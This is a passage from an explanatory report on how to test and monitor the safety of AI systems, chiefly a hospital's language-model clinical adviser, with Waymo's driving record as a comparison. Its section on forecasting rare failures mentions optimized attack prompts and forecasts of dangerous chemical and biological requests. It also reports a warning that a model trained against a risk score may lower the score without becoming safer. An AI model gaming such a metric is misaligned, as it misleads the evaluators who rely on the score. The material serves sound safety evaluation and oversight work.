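In this worst case, a good system's failure rate only just meets its goal, and a bad system's is only just above *p*, where a test is least likely to expose it.

The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues applies this to the 275 million miles. The engineering goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but the claim being tested is only that the car is as safe as human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence in the claim, while with 10% prior confidence, 476 million are needed.

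For the hospital, suppose the supplier's goal is one omission in 100,000 decisions and the claim is still 1 in 10,000. The formula gives:

| Prior confidence that the adviser meets the goal | Clean random cases needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the prior. An assessor who is already 95% confident that the adviser exceeds the requirement needs no test to be 95% confident that the adviser meets it. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about failure rates below that goal.

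The prior therefore needs evidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved as safe as expected. They also suggest relying on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. An adviser that runs on a language model has no comparable record. Few hospitals have published how such systems performed after introduction, so a prior of 90% would be hard to defend.

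Directed tests are another possible source of prior confidence. Kaur's analysis shows that their value depends on how differently safe and unsafe systems respond to them. Suppose 90% of unsafe advisers fail a set of stress scenarios, but only 10% of safe ones do. If the new adviser passes, an assessor who was 50% confident in it can be 90% confident. That would reduce the number of random cases needed in the table above from 32,700 to 8,300. If 85% of safe advisers also failed the same scenarios, passing would raise that confidence only to 60%. These rates are illustrative. To learn the real ones, the hospital would have to try its scenarios on advisers already known to be safe or unsafe.

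#### How much a convenient assumption can save

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared the conservative method with the common prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely. They calculated how many failure-free runs would give about 99% confidence that the next 46 runs would also be failure-free. The common prior required 4,602 runs and the conservative one required 46,861. Both calculations give the same total probability to each of three ranges of failure rates, but the common prior also spreads that probability evenly within each range. This extra assumption, for which the assessor may have no evidence, reduces the number of runs required by about nine-tenths.

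After a failure, developers may want to repair the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. One failure then raises the number of runs needed from 4,602 to 9,229 under the common prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 under the conservative one. With some weaker prior beliefs, no number of later successes can restore the claim after a single failure.

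Conservative inference still requires independence. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier results in which small departures from independence had a large effect. Zhao and colleagues also show that a prior that is the worst case for one measure, such as the average failure rate, can be too optimistic for another, such as confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit.

#### Carrying results over to a new version

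The same approach can estimate how much testing a new version needs. Suppose version 3.2 of the adviser has handled 8,300 test cases without a failure, and the hospital was 90% confident before testing that it met its goal. If the hospital is certain that version 3.3 is no worse, the old results carry over and it needs no new cases. If it is 99% confident of this, it needs about 2,400 new cases, and if it is 80% confident, about 22,000.

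The last figure is higher than the 8,300 that version 3.2 needed from scratch, which seems paradoxical. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars and attribute it to the change in assumptions. The calculation for the old version assumed 90% confidence that it met a demanding goal. The calculation for the new version assumes only an 80% chance that it is no worse than the old one, and sets no limit on how much worse it might be in the other 20%. A hospital with separate evidence about version 3.3 should use that too.

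### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some evaluators try to predict rare failures from near failures. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that produced a safe answer in the test may still have a 1% chance of producing a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the elicitation probability and uses the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values among many more questions.

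The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *P* of every question in the test set.
2. Convert each value to a score, −log(−log *P*), which rises as *P* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of questions that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

In a simplified hospital example, the evaluators run the adviser many times on each of 1,000 charts. One chart in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a dangerous omission, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. On the transformed scale, a straight line through these two points gives the following forecast:

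| Share of charts | Chance of a dangerous omission on such a chart | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% or more | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% or more | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% or more | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% or more | Forecast |

The hospital makes 100,000 decisions a year, so it should expect to encounter a chart on which the adviser makes a mistake about one time in eight. It can learn this even if the adviser omitted nothing on its first run through the 1,000 charts.

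Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes much less work than sampling and grading thousands of answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

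A forecast that can be off by a factor of ten can't distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000, so it can't confirm the hospital's claim. The claim also concerns the average over all decisions, while the highest risk describes a single chart. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer in a whole deployment, which is closer to what the hospital wants, but the average error was larger than a factor of ten even with 1,000 test requests. The method is more useful as an early warning that shows developers which charts to examine before an omission happens.

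It also assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as questions in use. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that distribution, and their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test. Because each line depends on ten values, another test set of the same size can give a noticeably different answer.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested the method in a harder setting. They applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

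They trace such errors to the failure of either of two conditions. The highest scores must keep following the straight line far beyond the test, and the test must include the kinds of input that cause the highest scores in use. The second condition fails when a kind of input is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. In one of their artificial tasks, optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line was then based only on ordinary prompts and did not reflect the dangerous ones. A hospital that tests a system on 1,000 charts could miss a rare kind of patient in the same way.

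Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In the task with the optimized attacks, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest risk. The models were small and the main tasks were artificial. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so evaluators should also check it with measurements not used in training.

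Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result. They took 7,725 reworded versions of 309 harmful requests, estimated the risk of a random 30%, and used those estimates to predict accurately how likely the other 70% were to contain a request above a given risk. But the 70% was only a little over twice as large as the 30%, and rewordings of almost every original request must have appeared in both. The experiment therefore didn't test forecasting for a much larger deployment or an unfamiliar kind of input, the two conditions that make it hard.

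Evaluators can also estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages instead of extrapolating. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that sets successive levels of severity, so that about a tenth of the responses from each level should reach the next. Four such levels correspond to a probability of 1 in 10,000. The researchers tested the method on excessively long answers from ten open-weight and two frontier models, and on endless repetition from the open-weight ones. Computers can measure answer length automatically, but to use the method on the ward, the hospital would need a similarly reliable scale for how close a recommendation came to a dangerous omission.

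## Adding evidence from live use

Even 30,000 clean results on randomly chosen charts would show only how the adviser performs on past records, with nobody acting on its advice. Live use is needed to show how it performs on data as they arrive and what busy nurses do with its recommendations. Because live use also puts patients at risk, the hospital should begin by recording the advice without showing it to nurses. It can then show the advice on a few wards under close review, and extend it to the others only while monitoring continues.

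### Silent running

In silent running, the adviser processes live records and stores its recommendations where the nurses can't see them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect patient care.

Results on live patients can be very different from those on old records. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 on old records to 0.50 on live patients, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of live patients. The fall is not always so large. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision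 Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 20 studies, found that some tools did worse in live use than on past data but still reduced deaths among high-risk patients.

Silent running on the ward would show how late blood results arrive, how often a data feed stops, and how many alarms the adviser would raise in a night. The nurses' decisions, made without advice, would also give the hospital a baseline.

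The panel needs to grade only some of the decisions. Suppose that eight weeks of silent running cover 15,000 decisions. The nurse and the adviser disagree on 600, both escalate in 600, and both carry on in 13,800. The panel could grade all 600 disagreements and a random 400 of the cases where both carried on, since both may overlook the same patient. Each dangerous omission among those 400 represents about 35 among the 13,800, so even one would put the estimated rate above 20 per 10,000 decisions, though with a very wide margin of error. The panel should also read the chart of every patient who went to intensive care within a day of a decision where both carried on.

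Silent running carries an ethical risk. The adviser may correctly flag a patient who gets no help because nobody sees the flag. To reduce this risk, a clinician away from the ward could read urgent recommendations within the hour and phone the nurse if the danger is clear. Evaluators should log each call and analyze those patients separately, because the call may have changed what happened to them.

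The hospital should not show the advice to nurses if the omission rate is above the limit, or if the adviser fails on a kind of patient it handled well in the scenarios and nobody can explain why. The hospital also needs its own written protocol for the silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports a lack of clear guidelines for silent trials and huge variation in how researchers run them, so a supplier's statement that its product "passed a silent trial" means little without details of how the trial was run.

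### Limited use with close review

Next, the hospital might switch the adviser on for two wards and have a senior nurse check every recommendation within an hour. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues began on a similar scale, at two public health facilities in Kenya (*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, 2026). Sivanathan and colleagues note that in the study of AMIE with 100 patients, a physician supervised every conversation and could halt it.

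Limited live use shows how nurses respond with real patients on a busy ward. They may wait for the adviser before calling a doctor they would once have called immediately, or doctors may start to ignore calls that begin with "the computer says". These habits develop over weeks, so scenarios are poor at revealing them.

The main risk is that bad advice can now harm someone. Close review reduces that risk, but it makes the results look better than they will be later, because the senior nurse catches mistakes and the others know that someone is watching. The hospital should therefore count every dangerous omission by the adviser, including those a person corrected in time.

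The hospital also has to decide in advance what would stop the rollout. Suppose the two wards make 5,000 decisions in this period. An adviser exactly at the limit of 1 dangerous omission in 10,000 decisions would have about a 39% chance of making at least one, but only about a 1.4% chance of making three or more. The hospital could pause the rollout after the first omission until it understands the cause, and end it after the third.

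Someone other than the adviser's sponsors should have the power to stop it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kenyan trial in which an independent safety board carried out an early review after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend that the investigators change, suspend or end the trial. The investigators had to report every serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours of learning of it.

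### Wider use with monitoring

The adviser has to be used widely before there are enough decisions to reveal rare failures, and for a long time before the hospital can tell whether nurses become complacent or lose skills. By the time a problem appears in the figures, the adviser may have affected thousands of patients. The hospital will also lose its comparison group if it introduces the adviser on every ward at once. Introducing it on two wards at a time, in random order, would keep some wards available for comparison for longer.

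In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three oversight roles: correcting single outputs in real time, monitoring performance across many cases, and enforcing rules and contracts. On a ward, these roles might fall to the nurse, an analyst and a compliance officer. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. An analyst who notices a rising omission rate but has to wait for next month's committee meeting before anything can be done is in that position.

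The analyst could track the share of reviews without advice, the number of alarms per shift, and how often nurses overrule the adviser. If nurses overrule it less often, the advice may have improved or the nurses may have stopped checking it. To find out which, the hospital should repeat the scenario test with some of the same nurses, because planting bad advice on a real ward would be dangerous. It should suspend the adviser if a figure crosses a limit that it wrote down beforehand, and make sure that the ward can work safely without the adviser. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, found limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice.

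### Sixteen clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced an AI adviser in February 2024. When clinicians pressed a button in the patient's electronic record, GPT-4o, long since overtaken by newer models, commented on their notes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review a random sample of 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the adviser.

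| Finding | Consultations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The advice agreed fully or mostly with local guidelines | 1,455 of 1,469 | 99% |
| The advice included an actively harmful recommendation | 115 of 1,469 | 7.8% |
| The clinician adopted the harmful advice fully or partly | 67 of 115 | 58% |
| Follow-up found that the harmful advice had led to an adverse outcome | None | 0% |

Sivanathan and colleagues give the third figure as 59%, apparently by adding the rounded shares for full adoption (22%) and partial adoption (37%).

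The first two rows report answers to separate questions, so a response could pass the guideline question and still be judged harmful. At least 101 of the 115 harmful responses did so, since only 14 responses failed the guideline question. Each response contained several paragraphs, and one that suggests the right tests and follow-up can agree "mostly" with the guidelines but recommend an unsuitable drug. A response can also give the correct treatment for the diagnosis in the notes but overlook a more dangerous one. Unsuitable medication accounted for 54 of the harmful responses, and missing an important possible diagnosis for 37.

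The harm figure is uncertain. Most consultations had only one reviewer, and 10 of the 37 cases rated as major safety concerns came from a single reviewer. When the researchers audited the major cases, they found many were judgement calls. Most of these involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down.

This may also help explain the study's most worrying comparison. Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice, but reduced the risk to the patient in only 118 consultations and kept to a potentially harmful plan in 362 where the advice would have helped. Clinicians have to change the plan to follow this kind of helpful advice, but can "adopt" advice that endorses an existing mistake without changing anything. Some of the "adopted" harm may therefore have been the clinician's own error, which the adviser failed to correct but did not cause.

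The absence of adverse outcomes is only partly reassuring. Penda Health's own quality team looked for them in follow-up records and incident reports, which may not include patients who went elsewhere for care. Even if the team missed nothing, finding no harm in 67 cases is compatible with harm in about 4% of such cases. The review also came too late to protect any of the patients in it, since Penda advertised for reviewers in January 2025, four months after the last of these consultations.

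Some of the errors depended on local context, and a general test set would probably have missed them. The model read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where lower readings are normal.

#### The randomized trial

The trial with the safety board took place in the same 16 clinics between April and July 2025. It tested a later version of the tool, which commented automatically and marked its concerns in green, yellow or red. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool, and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms, emergency care or a missed diagnosis.

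Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, however, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients treated with the tool but only 401 of the others.

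The tool improved the clinicians' written diagnoses and treatment plans. It would have looked like a clear success in a test that graded only these, but the trial did not show that patients were better off. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues say that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

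### Waymo's record on streets and freeways

Few AI systems have as much operating evidence as Waymo's driverless taxis. By Waymo's own analysis, they covered more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026 and were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of roughly 1,025. Waymo could not have obtained this kind of evidence from its simulated replays of fatal crashes.

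Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

The result depends on which crashes count and which human drivers provide the comparison. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, describes an outside analysis that counted only crashes the police would probably have recorded. The researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies met this standard. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, and they too concluded that its cars crash less often than people do.

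On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless banned the cars from the state's freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

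It was the second such pause of the year. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective actions, and freeway rides had gradually resumed from late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department based the ban on "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones".

The crash figures and the ban are compatible because a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count, even though it may have put workers in danger. The 82% is also an average over mostly ordinary driving. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared its crashes with human benchmarks for surface streets, and the company had offered freeway trips in California only since November 2025. The figure is therefore weak evidence about freeways and even weaker evidence about freeway construction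 zones.

MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the 270 million miles. A long record can therefore be impressive evidence about a series of versions without establishing the failure rate of the newest one.

Much of this applies to advisory systems. A hospital should count both failures and decisions, compare its results with those of similar patients treated without the adviser, and report rare situations separately. It can also withdraw part of a service and keep the rest, as Waymo did when it kept driving on city streets. If the adviser fails on patients who take steroids, the hospital can switch it off only for them.

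Errors are harder to count when a system gives advice, because a dangerous omission can go unrecorded if the nurse ignores the advice or the patient recovers anyway. An advisory system with few recorded incidents may be safe, or attentive users may be catching its errors. The hospital can tell which only if it stores every recommendation and has the panel grade a random sample.

### How new incidents enter the test set

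When live use produces an incident, the hospital can build a test case from it, as it did from older records. The hospital should tell the supplier about the incident at once rather than seal the case until the next version arrives, because sealing it would hide a dangerous fault from the only people who can repair it.

From then on, the case is no longer unseen and becomes a regression test, which checks whether a known fault has returned. A failure is important, but a pass is weak evidence of how the system will perform for other patients, because the developers may have repaired only that example.

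The hospital can learn more from the incident if it writes related cases before telling the supplier. If the adviser missed an infection in a confused patient on steroids, the evaluators might write ten cases with other drugs that hide infection and other signs recorded only in free text. They could give five to the supplier with the original incident and keep the other five sealed. If the next version passes the first five but fails three of the sealed ones, the repair was too narrow. Waymo's construction-zone incidents returned after its corrective actions, which shows why this check matters. Sealed cases become less useful each time they are used, so testing each repair uses up some of the test material.

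Incidents also cluster in the types of case where the adviser has failed before. After a few years, the regression set may contain 80 cases of hidden infection and two of internal bleeding, so the hospital should keep this set separate from the random sample it uses to estimate the failure rate.

### Retesting after a change

The adviser can change without anyone installing a new version. A supplier may replace the model on its servers, or the hospital's laboratory may start reporting a result in different units. What needs retesting depends on what the change can affect:

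| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | Any recommendation may change | Regression cases, new sealed cases, a silent run and the nurses' responses |
| New prompt | The advice may follow the new wording too closely | The same cases, plus ordinary patients to whom the new wording should not apply |
| New data source | Values may be late, missing or in another format | A silent run on the live feed, and cases with missing or conflicting data |
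| New alert threshold | Omissions fall as false alarms rise, or the reverse | Stored risk scores against the new threshold, then the nurses' responses |
| New screen layout | Nurses may overlook or over-trust the advice | The nurses and the adviser together |

Prompts need more caution than they usually get. In one case from Agweyu and colleagues' review of the Kenyan clinics, the advice reflected the wording of the prompt rather than the patient's needs. Access settings can matter too, as in the later trial, where a configuration error temporarily gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool.

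The easiest way to test a new version is to run it silently beside the old one. If the two give different recommendations in 150 of 10,000 live decisions, the panel needs to grade only those 150 to learn which version made dangerous omissions more often in that period. The panel will learn nothing about patients whom both versions missed, so the comparison can show that the new version is better without showing that it is good enough.

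### When the mix of decisions changes

The failure rate can rise even if the adviser stays exactly the same. At first, nurses consult it at every review. After a year, they have stopped using it for most routine patients but still consult it about all the others. With invented failure rates, the effect would be:

| Situation class | Omissions per 10,000 decisions in the class | Decisions in year 1 | Omissions in year 1 | Decisions in year 2 | Omissions in year 2 |
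|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.2 | 90,000 | 1.8 | 23,300 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous | 2 | 9,000 | 1.8 | 9,000 | 1.8 |
| Rapid deterioration | 40 | 900 | 3.6 | 900 | 3.6 |
| Rapid deterioration with conflicting data | 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Total | | 100,000 | 9.2 | 33,300 | 7.9 |

The overall rate rises from 0.92 to about 2.4 per 10,000 decisions, so the hospital's claim is now false, even though the expected number of omissions has fallen from 9.2 to 7.9 a year. The hospital should monitor both figures and recalculate the rate whenever the mix of classes changes.

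In July 2024, clinicians used the Kenyan tool in 29% to 54% of consultations, depending on the clinic. By September, use exceeded 60% in seven of the 16 clinics and had reached 81% in one. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have chosen to use the tool for harder cases. If so, the 7.8% harm rate applies to that harder mix of cases and could differ for the later version, which commented on every consultation.

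### Legal duties to test and monitor

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to test them before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. They must then collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life. Organizations that use such a system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people. Gaube and colleagues point out that Article 14 also requires human oversight. A substantially modified system must undergo a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

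Under the original text, these duties applied from August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A hospital should check in the amended text which date applies to its adviser.

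In the United States, the rules for an adviser depend first on whether it is a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An adviser that displays only a risk score would not be exempt. Device manufacturers must generally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days about deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, and hospitals must report such deaths within 10 working days. Since December 2022, the FDA has also been able to approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device. The plan describes each kind of change and how the manufacturer will test it. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

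FDA authorization does not show that a device improves patients' health. HealthDay (2026) reports a study that found researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 authorized AI devices for clinical effectiveness. Some AI advisers are not regulated as devices at all. Kenya's regulator decided that the tool in the randomized trial was outside its scope, so the trial's safety board had no counterpart there.
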